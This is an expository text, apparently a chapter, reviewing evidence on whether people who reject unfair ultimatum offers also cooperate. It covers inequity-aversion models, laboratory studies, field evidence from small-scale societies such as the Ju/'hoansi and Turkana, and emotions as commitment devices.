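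Of the many participants who never punished, 72% said they would have reduced somebody's bonus if it had been free, so indifference does not fully explain their choice. People who were more generous in a separate test of dividing money were more likely never to punish. When generous people did punish, they were more likely to do it in the way that made payoffs more equal. This fits poorly with strong reciprocity, which predicts that generous people will be especially willing to pay to punish, as the cooperators in Zurich were.

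## Do the people who reject unfair offers also cooperate?

Researchers have to observe the same people in both games to find out whether a responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 would also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If each person makes one choice in each game, there are four possible combinations.

| | Cooperates in the dilemma | Defects in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejects low offers** | Strong reciprocators | People who are spiteful or only mind being behind |
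| **Accepts low offers** | People who want the largest total | People who care only about their own money |

Strong reciprocity, the hypothesis that one disposition leads people both to cooperate and to punish, predicts that most people do both or neither. Falk and Fischbacher's theory implies the same, because it uses a single number to measure how much each person cares about repaying both kindness and harm. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) point out in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* that some evolutionary models leave out people who punish but don't cooperate. But if responders reject mainly to protect their status, their rejections may not predict whether they cooperate.

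### What inequity aversion predicts

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, responders reject low offers if α, their dislike of earning less than others, is high enough. Whether they also cooperate depends mainly on a separate parameter, β, their dislike of earning more than others.

In the earlier dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who expects the other to cooperate gets 3 by cooperating. Defecting brings in 5 but also puts the player 5 ahead, so it is worth 5 − 5β. Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, that is, if β is at least 0.4.

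A player who expects the other to defect should always defect too. Cooperating would earn nothing and leave the player 5 behind, which is worth −5α, while defecting is worth 1. If both players have a β of at least 0.4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and the players' choices depend on what they expect from each other. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p should cooperate if

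p × (5β − 2) ≥ (1 − p) × (1 + 5α).

For example, a player with a β of 0.6 and an α of 0.6 has to be at least 80% sure that the other will cooperate. With the same β and an α of 2, the player has to be 92% sure. A strong dislike of being behind makes people reject more offers but also makes them more afraid of cooperating alone. The model therefore predicts that, among people with the same β, those who reject more offers will cooperate less.

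However, Fehr and Schmidt also assume that β is never larger than α. Cooperators in this dilemma need a β of at least 0.4, so their α must also be at least 0.4, and they should reject any offer below 22%. Under this assumption, everyone who cooperates should reject an offer of 2 out of 10, although many people who reject it may still defect.

### The same people in several games

In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), Yamagishi and colleagues compared how people responded to unfair offers with how they behaved in the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second, and the experimenter usually triples it. The second player then decides how much to return. If the first player sends 10, the second receives 30 and could return 15, leaving each with 15.

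The first player may send money in the hope of getting more back, but in a one-shot game the second player gains nothing materially by returning any. The amount returned is therefore a good measure of positive reciprocity. If people reject unfair offers and repay kind acts out of the same preference for fairness, those who reject more offers should also return more money.

Yamagishi and colleagues found no correlation between the tendency to reject unfair offers and returning money in the trust game or behaving prosocially in the other games. When they questioned participants afterwards, the answers supported the view that people reject unfair offers to avoid accepting an inferior status.

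A missing correlation means little if people's choices are mostly random. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand addressed this problem in 2014 by having 576 people play several cooperation games and several punishment games, including the ultimatum game. The average correlation was 0.41 between two cooperation games and 0.23 between two punishment games, but close to zero between a cooperation game and a punishment game.

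These figures allow a rough check on whether noise could hide a single trait. If all the games were imperfect measures of one trait, the average correlation between a cooperation game and a punishment game should be about √(0.41 × 0.23), or 0.31. Even if they measured two traits correlated at 0.5, it should be about 0.15. With 576 people, chance rarely shifts a correlation by more than 0.08, so noise is unlikely to explain a result close to zero.

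The correlation of 0.23 is itself weak, since behaviour in one punishment game accounts for only about 5% of the variation in another. People who reject low offers are somewhat more likely to punish in other games, but one game is not enough evidence to classify people as punishers or non-punishers.

### Measuring α and β in individuals

*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) tested the inequity model by estimating both numbers for each person. The 72 participants at Royal Holloway, a college near London, played four games and learned the results only at the end. The experimenters then paid them for one game chosen at random. The analysis covers the 61 people whose answers gave clear estimates.

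Blanco and colleagues estimated α from each person's minimum acceptable offer in an ultimatum game over £20. They estimated β from a modified dictator game, in which dictators chose either to keep £20 and leave the other person nothing, or to have both get the same amount, which varied from nothing to £20. Someone who is indifferent between keeping £20 and both getting £12 has 20 − 20β = 12, so their β is 0.4.

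The correlation between α and β was −0.03. In 23 of the 61 people, β was larger than α, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. Without that assumption, the model gives no reason to expect cooperators to reject low offers.

Participants also played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and the other responded. Each player earned £14 if both cooperated and £10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got £17 and the cooperator got £7. Each participant said what they would do in both roles.

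A second mover whose partner has cooperated knows the outcome of each choice. Cooperating gives £14 each, while defecting is worth 17 − 10β, so anyone with a β above 0.3 should cooperate. First movers have to consider how likely the other player is to exploit them. If they had known everyone's β and expected second movers to follow the model, they should have cooperated if their α was below 0.52.

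| | First mover | Second mover, after cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| People who should have cooperated, according to the model | 30 | 41 |
| People who did cooperate | 21 | 23 |
| Cooperation among those who should have | 33% | 46% |
| Cooperation among everyone else | 35% | 20% |

The model predicted the number of first movers who would cooperate closely enough that chance could explain the difference, but it didn't help predict which people would cooperate. It greatly overestimated how many second movers would cooperate, although those with a higher β were more likely to do so. Public goods contributions followed the same pattern as first moves. The model predicted that 20 people would give nothing and 17 did, but 13 of the 20 people it identified gave something.

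These results weaken much of the earlier support for the model, because Fehr and Schmidt had compared different groups in different games. A mixture of α and β values can match the average behaviour in two games even if the people who fit the theory in one game don't fit it in the other. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the model stands in for several motives, which vary from game to game and aren't closely related within a person.

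The minimum acceptable offer had a correlation of −0.03 with cooperating as first mover and 0.19 with cooperating as second mover. With only 61 people, the second figure is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.06 to 0.42, so a moderate link remains possible. Cooperative choices were more closely related to each other. Cooperating as second mover had a correlation of 0.43 with cooperating as first mover and 0.41 with contributing to the public good.

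One result does favour strong reciprocity. Eleven people were consistently uncooperative. They defected in both roles of the dilemma, contributed less than half of their money to the public good and did not offer an equal split in the ultimatum game. Their minimum acceptable offers were lower than the others', as we would expect of people who care only about money. However, people who would accept little also tended to offer little as proposers (a correlation of 0.40), perhaps because they expected others to be like themselves. Part of the difference therefore comes from using ultimatum offers to define who was uncooperative.

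### Fair-minded and spiteful rejecters

A correlation near zero could also mean that two opposite types of people cancel each other out. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people cooperate and 50 reject low offers. If 30 of the rejecters cooperate and 20 defect, and the accepters divide in the same way, the correlation is zero. The numbers would be the same whether the 30 people who both cooperate and reject are strong reciprocators, whose effect on the correlation is offset by 20 spiteful rejecters, or people with two unrelated habits.

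In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) looked for the two types with a finer measure of generosity, comparing people's answers as responders with what they gave as dictators. A fair-minded person should give half and reject unequal offers. A selfish person should give nothing but accept any positive offer. A spiteful person should also give nothing, but reject unequal offers to keep the proposer from getting ahead.

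The first experiment surveyed a representative sample of 754 adults in a Spanish city at home, and the second involved 623 first-year university students. The sum to be split was €20 in both, and one participant in ten received real money. Brañas-Garza and colleagues counted people as rejecters only if they would reject every offer below half, including €8. By this standard, 45% of the adults and 19% of the students were rejecters.

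| | City residents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecters who gave half as dictators | 70% | 72% |
| Rejecters who gave nothing | 17% | 15% |
| Rejecters who gave something in between | 13% | 13% |

People who gave half as dictators and people who gave nothing rejected offers about equally often, and both groups rejected more often than people who gave something in between. If generosity and rejection were unrelated, the three groups should have had similar rejection rates. These rates are better evidence than the table alone, which doesn't show that fairness makes people reject, because more dictators gave half than gave nothing overall.

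This U-shaped relationship supports the idea that opposite types partly cancel out. It also suggests that ordinary correlations are a poor test when the second game is a dictator game. A prisoner's dilemma with two choices can't show a U-shape, so researchers would need a version with intermediate levels of cooperation or separate evidence about people's motives.

When someone rejects unequal offers and also gives nothing, Brañas-Garza and colleagues consider it an unmistakable sign of competitive spite. But in the inequity model, a person with a high α and a β near zero, who minds being behind and is indifferent to being ahead, would make the same two choices without taking pleasure in beating others.

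*Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* (Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues, 2015) studied 713 residents of Granada, who chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, and played both roles in an ultimatum game. The most impatient people demanded 5.8 percentage points more as responders and offered 4.4 points less as proposers than the most patient. People who wanted fairness should have demanded more but also offered more.

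Poor planning could produce the same pattern, since impatient people may not foresee that low offers and high demands lead to rejections. Espín and colleagues tested this by calculating what each person would earn on average. Impatient people did not earn significantly less, but their partners did, which fits spite better than poor planning. The differences are small, though, and the study adds little independent evidence because it comes from largely the same research team and apparently the same city survey as Brañas-Garza's first experiment.

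### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Generosity in a laboratory game may be a poor measure of altruism in ordinary life. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) compared 16 Americans and Canadians who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 28 similar people who had not. Each responded to 24 offers of 20%, 30% or 45% of various sums. The researchers invented the proposers but presented them, with photographs, as earlier participants.

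Donors and non-donors rejected offers at similar rates. If rejection were a form of altruism, donors should have rejected more. A purely altruistic responder would have accepted every offer, because rejecting leaves both people poorer, but the donors rejected some. With only 16 donors, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about everyday helpfulness, such as holding doors open or letting others go ahead in a queue. Those with higher scores rejected more offers of 30%, though not of 20%. The donors scored no higher than the others. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire measures how closely people follow social norms. In a separate survey, 100 Americans rated both turning down an unfair deal and ordinary helpful acts as things that many people should do. They rated donating a kidney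 to a stranger as less common and less expected.

On this account, people who follow norms both help in everyday ways and reject unfair offers, while unusual altruism is largely unrelated to either. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers tried several questionnaires as predictors in a small sample, so the result needs to be replicated.

Researchers who classify people by how they divide money have found mixed results. In Buskens's Utrecht experiment, prosocial responders rejected unfair ultimatum offers more often than selfish ones did. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues used a similar test and found no clear difference at any level of unfairness. In their test, the prosocial choice gives the two people a large total and equal payoffs. The test may therefore pick out people who like equality, who would also have reason to reject unequal offers. A link between prosocial choices on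 this test and rejection wouldn't show that people who cooperate at a cost to themselves also punish.

### Contributors and punishers in group games

If cooperators are the ones who punish free riders, people who contribute more to a public good should also punish low contributors more often. Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014) tested this in *'Altruistic' and 'antisocial' punishers are one and the same*, using data that Herrmann and colleagues had collected in 16 cities. Within each group of four, they compared how much each member contributed when punishment was impossible with how often that member later punished low contributors.

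The average correlation was −0.01, and with 247 usable groups, the margin of error runs only from about −0.08 to 0.06. But people who often punished low contributors also tended to punish high contributors. That correlation averaged 0.29 and was positive in every city, from 0.06 in Athens to 0.65 in Riyadh.

Players who didn't understand punishment and used it at random could have created this second correlation. Eriksson and colleagues reply that players punished low contributors 46% of the time they had the chance, high contributors 18% of the time, and those who contributed the group's median amount only 8% of the time. Random punishment would have produced similar rates for all three.

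They then ran a new experiment with 160 people in Sweden. In some rounds, each player decided how much of another member's money to put into the common pot. A large contribution helped the group at that member's expense. In the ordinary rounds, some players had punished low contributors but never high ones, so they seemed to be defending cooperation. When somebody else controlled their money, 60% of these players punished that person at least once for contributing a lot of it, while only 37% did so for a low contribution.

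Eriksson and colleagues conclude that people have a general tendency to punish, which doesn't specifically serve cooperation. Players may instead have thought it unfair to be generous with money that wasn't theirs. The same sense of fairness could then lead a person to punish free riders in one game and overly generous strangers in the other. Either way, the punishers were not simply trying to raise the group's earnings.

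### Free riders who punish free riding

Several experiments seem to contradict these results. In Falk's three-player prisoner's dilemma, for instance, cooperators punished defectors much more often than defectors punished one another. Weber and colleagues argue that such comparisons don't separate people's dispositions from their expectations. Someone willing to cooperate will look like a free rider if they expect the others to defect, while someone who contributes only for fear of punishment will look like a cooperator.

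A cooperator whose partner defects also has more reason to be angry than a defector whose partner defects, because only the cooperator has been exploited. To compare the two groups' willingness to punish, an experimenter needs free riders who have contributed and then seen somebody else contribute less.

Weber and colleagues did this in two experiments at the University of Nottingham. They first asked each participant how much they would contribute to a public good for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. This measures willingness to cooperate without requiring people to guess what others will do. They classified people who gave more when others gave more as conditional cooperators, and people who always gave nothing as free riders. In the first experiment, 49% of the 184 participants were conditional cooperators and 27% were free riders.

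Participants then played a single round in new groups, with 20 tokens each. When punishment was impossible, conditional cooperators contributed 7.4 tokens on average and free riders contributed 1.9. When it was possible, free riders contributed nearly as much as the others, which meant that many of them could now be exploited too.

A second experiment with 272 people varied how much punishment took from the target. The table shows the share of each type who punished when they met someone who contributed less than they did.

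| Tokens taken for each token spent | Conditional cooperators who punished | Free riders who punished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (first experiment) | 44% | 57% |
| 3 (second experiment) | 60% | 71% |
| 1 (second experiment) | 29% | 39% |

Free riders punished slightly more often than cooperators in all three comparisons, although chance could explain each difference. The comparisons involve only 46, 79 and 79 people, too few to show that the two types are exactly alike. Strong reciprocity predicts that cooperators punish and free riders leave it to others, but there is no sign of this in the results. The two types also reported similar anger at people who contributed less.

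An α above zero and a β of zero would explain why free riders punish when this narrows the gap, but not why they punish when the gap stays the same, as in the third row. Spite towards everyone doesn't explain this well either, since neither type often punished people who had contributed as much as they had. Weber and colleagues think that many people are willing to exploit others but resent being exploited.

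In a one-shot game, people who would never repay cooperation still punished mainly those who had contributed less than they themselves had. This makes it less likely that the missing correlations come only from fair-minded and spiteful people cancelling each other out. Eriksson and colleagues found that the same people tend to punish both high and low contributors, but this pattern comes mostly from groups that stayed together for ten rounds, where revenge for earlier fines could explain part of it.

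In *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2021) separated cooperation from punishment by making a minority of players immune to being punished. On average, these players learned to stop cooperating, even though the people around them cooperated a lot. Many still kept punishing others.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin see this as evidence against conditional cooperation too, since conditional cooperators in such groups should have kept contributing. That is hard to reconcile with Weber's finding that about half of participants said they would contribute more when others did. People may match others' contributions in a single round but learn over time that keeping their money pays better, or some may misunderstand the game at first. The two experiments' results differ on how many people cooperate willingly, but in both, people who contributed only under threat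 of punishment were still ready to pay to punish others.

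## Costly punishment outside the laboratory

Many people will pay to punish others in laboratory experiments, but they may seldom do so in ordinary life, where a punisher risks starting a feud and often has easier ways to respond. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of social science, made this argument in *Reciprocity* (Guala, 2012). He distinguished a narrow reading of the experiments, that they measure motives under controlled conditions, from a wide reading, that they reproduce a mechanism that also keeps people cooperating outside the laboratory.

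Guala largely accepts the narrow reading. The wide reading needs evidence from the field, and he thinks that evidence goes against it. He finds nothing to show that small egalitarian societies enforce cooperation through costly punishment. He adds that historians have found that communities usually rely on institutions that coordinate punishment, make it less costly and give people longer-term reasons to cooperate. He limits his conclusion to punishment. Repaying kindness may depend on a different mechanism from repaying harm, so people could still cooperate for unselfish reasons even if they rarely use costly punishment.

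### Punishing by withdrawing cooperation

People who deal with each other regularly can punish a defector by no longer cooperating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, someone who keeps cooperating with a defector gets 0 in each round, and someone who stops gets 1, so the cheated player gains 1 by withdrawing instead of paying 1 to impose a fine.

This can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and never cooperates again after that, and that the game continues after each round with probability δ (delta). Cooperating earns 3 in every round, or 3 / (1 − δ) on average over the whole game. Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

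3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

Guala calls this weak reciprocity, because it has to be profitable for the people who practise it. It works best when the future matters enough to the players, the group is small and everyone has reliable information about who defected. Supporters of strong reciprocity reply that large modern societies often fail to meet these conditions, so something else must sustain cooperation there.

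### Why punishment might be rare

In a commentary printed alongside Guala's article, Simon Gächter argued that effective punishment removes the need to punish. In his fifty-round public goods experiment, the 17 groups had 5,100 chances to punish and used 493 of them, just under 10%. The rate fell from 14.2% in the first half to 5.1% in the second. In the group with the median level of contributions, everybody contributed everything and nobody punished from the nineteenth round on, so someone who observed only the later rounds would have seen no punishment.

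Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr made the same point about taxes. The average American never pays a penalty for tax evasion, yet nobody doubts that prosecuting evaders matters. Johnson (2012) added that testing the wide reading therefore requires field experiments. He knew of only one, which supported the idea that costly punishment promotes cooperation.

These replies show that a low count of punishments is consistent with the wide reading, but we would also see few punishments if people cooperated for some other reason. A better test is how often people pay to punish someone who has broken a norm. If people comply because they expect this punishment, it should usually follow a violation.

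Gintis and Fehr also argued that punishment includes verbal criticism, which most people hate. Gächter agreed, and pointed out that confronting somebody can be unpleasant and may provoke retaliation. Counting criticism as punishment makes the wide reading easier to defend but also weaker, because few people would deny that communities use disapproval to enforce norms. The laboratory results are striking because people give up money to punish others, whereas they may lose very little by expressing disapproval.

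Joseph Henrich and Maciej Chudek conceded more, agreeing that models in which individuals punish separately and at their own cost do not describe how small-scale societies maintain norms. In the cross-cultural experiments that Henrich helped lead, people in communities of fewer than about 50 did little or no costly punishment. Henrich and Chudek objected mainly to how Guala described their side's views. They wrote that strong reciprocity is a label for patterns found in American and European experiments, not an evolutionary theory, and that many of their own models involve no such punishment.

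### Criticism in Ju/'hoansi camps

The Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia lived mainly by hunting and gathering until the 1970s. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analysed 308 conversations she noted down in their camps in 1974 and 1996–1997. She counted criticism as punishment, because people who complained harshly were unlikely to share food with the offender until their anger passed. By this definition, 171 conversations included punishment, while only 22 included praise.

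About a fifth of these cases went no further than mockery, joking or pantomime, and 2% involved violence. Groups of three or more people punished in 128 cases and individuals in 43. Men and women of every age and status took part, though people whom others considered strong both started and received criticism about twice as often as the rest.

Free riders, the main targets of punishment in public goods experiments, drew few complaints. Stinginess, greed and laziness together made up only 14% of the issues people raised, and just five of those 32 complaints were about low effort. But people who regularly produced little had lower standing, fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. When a hunter shared his meat badly, women complained aloud, while men said only in private that they would give him none of theirs next time.

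Punishers in a public goods game pay each time they punish. Wiessner followed up 124 cases of group punishment, usually for at least a year, and found that the punishers suffered some harm in 11 (9%). The harm ranged from tense relations to losing a member of the camp, and none of the 11 cases was about sharing or free riding. Offenders visibly reformed, or said they would, in 18 cases.

The Ju/'hoansi limited the harm from punishment partly by not always joining in. In 85 of the 128 group cases, at least one person present did not take part, which left the offender with enough support to stay. They usually aimed to correct people without losing them from the group. Even a hunter who went into exile after being accused of incest was a respected member of the community again two decades later.

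Wiessner sees some support here for strong reciprocity, because people risked violence or splitting the camp for benefits that everyone shared. She also points out that punishers gain from living in a peaceful camp. Nobody punished those who stayed out of a dispute, so fear of such punishment can't explain why others joined in. She could not record cases where people quietly stopped helping an offender, so her notes probably understate how often the Ju/'hoansi did this.

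### Bystanders who help the offender pay

The Enga, farmers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, can take a dispute to a formal court or to a village court that follows local custom. Wiessner (2020), in *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, studied 333 village court cases about marriage, property, land and injuries. Hearings were attended by 30 to 200 or more people. The magistrates typically ordered the offender to compensate the victim, and they did not call the police or recommend prison in any of these cases.

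Enga onlookers often paid to help the offender, whereas onlookers in the Zurich experiments paid to make a defector poorer. At one Enga hearing, a woman sought a divorce from a young man who drank and neglected his family. A local leader told the husband that he too had lost his father early, and contributed 160 kina to the wife's compensation. Of 42 settlements that Wiessner followed up, 27 ended with a larger payment than the court had ordered. Distant relatives and people unrelated to the offender made up 39% of contributors.

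They gave partly because a generous helper gains a reputation and can expect help in return, and partly to end the trouble before it spread. But in three of the 42 cases nobody contributed, because the offender was stingy, uncooperative or a repeat offender. As among the Ju/'hoansi, people responded to habitual offenders mainly by doing less for them.

Victims behaved more like the cheated players in the laboratory. Violent retaliation preceded the hearing in 153 cases (46%). The desire to hit back was common, and the community put its effort into containing it. The cases exclude murder and tribal fighting, which the Enga handle elsewhere, so Wiessner's findings may not hold for the worst offences.

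### Payments on Mentawai and beatings among the Turkana

Among the Mentawai, who grow crops on islands off Sumatra, victims punish wrongdoers themselves. For *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice* (2022), Singh and Garfield collected 444 cases of wrongdoing, such as theft and adultery. In most of them the victim's side demanded a payment, called tulou. Singh's *How justice works in a small-scale society* explains that the payment replaces what the victim lost and adds a penalty.

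Singh and Garfield found no case in which a third party directly punished the offender. *How do third parties help maintain cooperation?* (2023), a summary by the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse, reports that when offenders were punished for refusing to pay, the victim imposed the punishment. Outsiders more often mediated, especially between clans. Nearly 20% of offences led to no payment.

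Unlike a player who pays to fine a free rider in the laboratory, a Mentawai victim who obtains tulou gains from it. Demanding tulou could start a quarrel between clans, but a self-interested victim might well accept that risk. The cases come from 199 interviews, which Singh checked with other people where he could. Informants may have forgotten minor offences that nobody pursued, so the true share of offences that led to no payment may be higher.

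The best evidence for the wide reading comes from the Turkana, herders in Kenya who raid neighbouring groups for livestock. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 recent raids. A raiding party had several hundred members, most of whom were neither related nor in daily contact. Each man risked death for benefits that others would share, so he had good reason to hang back. Some men did, and their communities punished them for cowardice and desertion. The penalty could be a fine or a beating, according to Arizona State University's *Turkana people*.

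This is close to a public goods game with high stakes, no police and many people who barely know each other. But the community decides on the punishment and carries it out together, so no one has to bear the burden alone. Turkana who leave the punishing to others may also be punished themselves. In *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society* (Mathew, 2017), people heard stories about imaginary offenders and wanted to punish those who failed to punish, as well as those who punished irresponsibly. Joining in may therefore protect a person's standing, an incentive that anonymous players in a one-shot game don't have.

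| People | Evidence | Who punished or sought redress | Cost to them | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju/'hoansi | 171 conversations with criticism | Mostly groups | Some harm in 9% of group cases | Correct offenders and keep them in the camp |
| Enga | 333 village court cases | Victims, through the court | Risk of escalation | Compensate victims and restore relations |
| Mentawai | 444 offences | Victims and their clans | Usually repaid by the offender | Obtain payment and settle the conflict |
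| Turkana | 88 raids | The community | Shared | Deter cowardice and desertion |

The Turkana are the only one of these peoples whose punishment of free riders clearly sustains a large cooperative effort. They are also the only ones for whom the records concern warfare, where a deserter endangers everyone and the group can't simply do without him. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) compares 131 mostly non-industrial societies. Egalitarian societies and those that did not store food more often punished people by damaging their reputations, while societies with food stores more often took property. Garfield and colleagues did not record what punishers lost by punishing, so their survey can't show whether people punish at a loss to themselves.

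### Confronting strangers in public

Field experiments in cities come closer to the one-shot games, because the punisher and the offender will probably never meet again. In an experiment published in 2012, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had assistants break norms in front of passengers in the main subway station in Athens. A minority of passengers confronted them. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach later found that bystanders confronted offenders less often when they could instead punish them by withholding help.

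In a further experiment, published in 2016, the same three researchers found that bystanders did not punish a worse violation more often than a milder one. People were more worried that a serious offender would retaliate. Punishing someone in the street therefore seems to become riskier as the offence gets worse, whereas in the ultimatum game responders give up the least money when they reject the least fair offers. This may be one reason why laboratory punishers respond so clearly to unfairness and bystanders do not.

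In a study published in 2020, Catherine Molho and colleagues followed 257 people in daily life and collected reports of 1,507 norm violations. People were more likely to confront an offender, despite the risk, if they were the victim, had more power or valued the relationship. They were more likely to gossip if they had less power, if they cared less about the offender or if the violation was severe. These findings rely on self-reports, but they fit the field experiments.

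### What responders cannot do in the laboratory

A responder who gets a low offer in the ultimatum game can't complain, ask for more, warn others about the proposer or deal with somebody else. Adding just one of these options can make rejections much rarer, as seems to have happened when Xiao and Houser let responders send the proposer a note. The usual rejection rates therefore measure how many people will pay to punish when they have no other way to object, and are a poor guide to how often people would pay if they had another way.

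Where the money comes from also matters. Şule Güney and Ben Newell, in another commentary on Guala's article, pointed out that players usually divide a windfall from the experimenter, while people outside the laboratory mostly divide what somebody has worked for. In dictator games, players who have earned the money often give little or nothing. An uneven split that would look insulting in the standard game may therefore seem reasonable between an employer and a new assistant.

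Walking away from a bad deal can also be profitable when there are other partners. Suppose a responder turns down 2 out of 10 and has a probability q of finding someone who offers 4. Leaving then earns 4q on average, which is more than 2 if q is above one half. This looks just like a rejection in the ultimatum game, and it may cost the first proposer 8, but the responder is only acting in their own interest. So a worker quitting over low pay or a trader leaving a hard bargainer is not good evidence of costly punishment unless we know they had no better option.

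## Rejection and cooperation as commitment problems

People who reject unfair offers do not seem much more likely than others to cooperate, but rejecting and cooperating could still solve the same kind of problem. In both games, a player can gain by committing in advance to an act that will cost money when the time comes. But nobody will believe the commitment if the player is free to reconsider at the last step.

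The parallel is clearest if the players in the prisoner's dilemma move in turn. With the payoffs used earlier, a second player who has seen the first cooperate can earn 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting. A money-maximiser will defect. The first player foresees this and defects too, so both end up with 1. If the second player could make a binding promise to answer cooperation with cooperation, the first player would cooperate and both would get 3.

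The responder in an ultimatum game over 10 also moves last. The responder can expect 1 from a selfish proposer if free to decide after seeing the offer, but 5 if the proposer knows the responder must reject anything less. Committing in advance therefore earns the last mover an extra 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and an extra 4 in the ultimatum game.

### Threats and promises

The economist Schelling (1956) gives the classic account of this paradox in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling adds that this works unless the seller is enraged and keeps the house out of spite. In ultimatum game terms, the bet makes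 the buyer a proposer with a final offer, and the enraged seller is a responder who rejects it.

Schelling describes several ways to lend credibility to an otherwise empty threat like the responder's. People can stake their reputation on it, hand the decision to an agent who won't bear the loss, or pretend to want revenge so badly that they don't care what they lose. Schelling thought this last option was "most readily available to the truly revengeful".

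Promises raise a similar difficulty. Schelling describes a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but would have no reason to keep his promise once free. Both would be better off if he could make that promise binding. Schelling points out that companies value the right to be sued for this reason, since nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be made to keep its promises.

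One of the games in his essay has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. If the players move in turn, cooperation requires only one of them to be able to make a binding promise. If they move at the same time, as in the standard dilemma, both must be able to. A player who vows to cooperate whatever the other does will earn nothing against a selfish partner. The standard dilemma therefore requires more commitment than the ultimatum game, where only the responder has to be bound.

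### Emotions that bind

Players in an anonymous experiment can't commit themselves by signing contracts or hiring agents. The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions can commit people instead. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he modelled how people might benefit from tastes that commit them to acts they will later find unattractive. For example, a person who blushes when lying suffers for it at the time, but is easier to trust if others know about the blushing.

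Frank developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). According to Collins's (2012) summary, guilt can stop people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when punishing does them more harm than good. An article in the British magazine *Prospect* gives two of Frank's examples. Two partners in a restaurant could each cheat the other, but both do better if they are loyal. A farmer can deter a neighbour from wronging him if the neighbour expects him to retaliate in anger.

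The essayist Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to both games. He argued that trust and friendship help people in a prisoner's dilemma, where two calculating players would both defect, and that anger helps responders in the ultimatum game. In his example, a sultan threatens to kill anyone who elopes with his daughter. After an elopement, beheading the culprit would gain the sultan nothing, but a suitor would be unwise to count on an angry sultan to spare him for that reason.

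Frank's account links the games without requiring the same people to cooperate and reject offers, because guilt and anger are different emotions and a person may be prone to one but not the other. The near-zero correlations between cooperating and punishing therefore contradict strong reciprocity but not Frank's theory. They don't support his theory either, since it would also be compatible with a strong correlation.

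Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object to the game theory behind Frank's idea. They read him as saying that people can rationally cooperate in a game where defecting has the higher payoff, and they agree with Binmore that this makes no mathematical sense. Payoffs in game theory are supposed to include everything a player cares about. If guilt takes 3 off the 5 a player gets for cheating a cooperator, defecting is worth 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does.

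Ross and Dumouchel think emotions can help people commit in assurance games. They regard emotions as social signals that help people agree on which game they are playing, rather than as inner states. Their point about payoffs also applies to anger, whether or not they are right about what emotions are. If hurting a greedy proposer is worth more than 2 to a responder, rejecting an offer of 2 is the better choice. An emotion makes a threat or promise credible by changing what the person wants, so people who act on it needn't be irrational.

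An emotion can influence the other player only if that player can detect it. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) reviews the pair's own experiments on whether facial expressions make threats and promises more believable. In an online ultimatum game over $1, the proposer saw a written demand and a short video of the responder before making an offer. The responder was played by an actress who looked either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more if she looked angry. Her expression made no difference when she demanded half, which proposers would have believed anyway.

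Their prisoner's dilemma experiment gave a different result. Players talked before choosing, and the researchers coded their expressions from video. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but seeing more smiles did not clearly make their partners cooperate. The partners may have distrusted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage. Other experiments have found that people cooperate more with partners who smile.

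These results partly support Frank's theory, since they show that an angry face can make a threat more effective. But a trained actress performed the anger in this experiment. If people can fake anger convincingly, proposers should learn to ignore it, and it would no longer work as a commitment. The experiment also didn't test whether angry responders carry out their threats.

Results from the impunity game, where rejecting an offer costs only the responder, are mixed on whether emotions commit people to rejecting unfair offers. The frequent rejections in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* suggest that they do, but the much lower rate in the Utrecht experiment suggests that the commitment is often weak.

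### Where the analogy breaks down

The two commitments have very different effects on the money the players take home.

| | Dilemma in which players move in turn | Ultimatum game over 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Last mover free to reconsider | 1 each | 9 for the proposer, 1 for the responder |
| Last mover bound in advance | 3 each | 5 each |
| Effect of commitment on the total | Rises from 2 to 6 | Stays at 10 |
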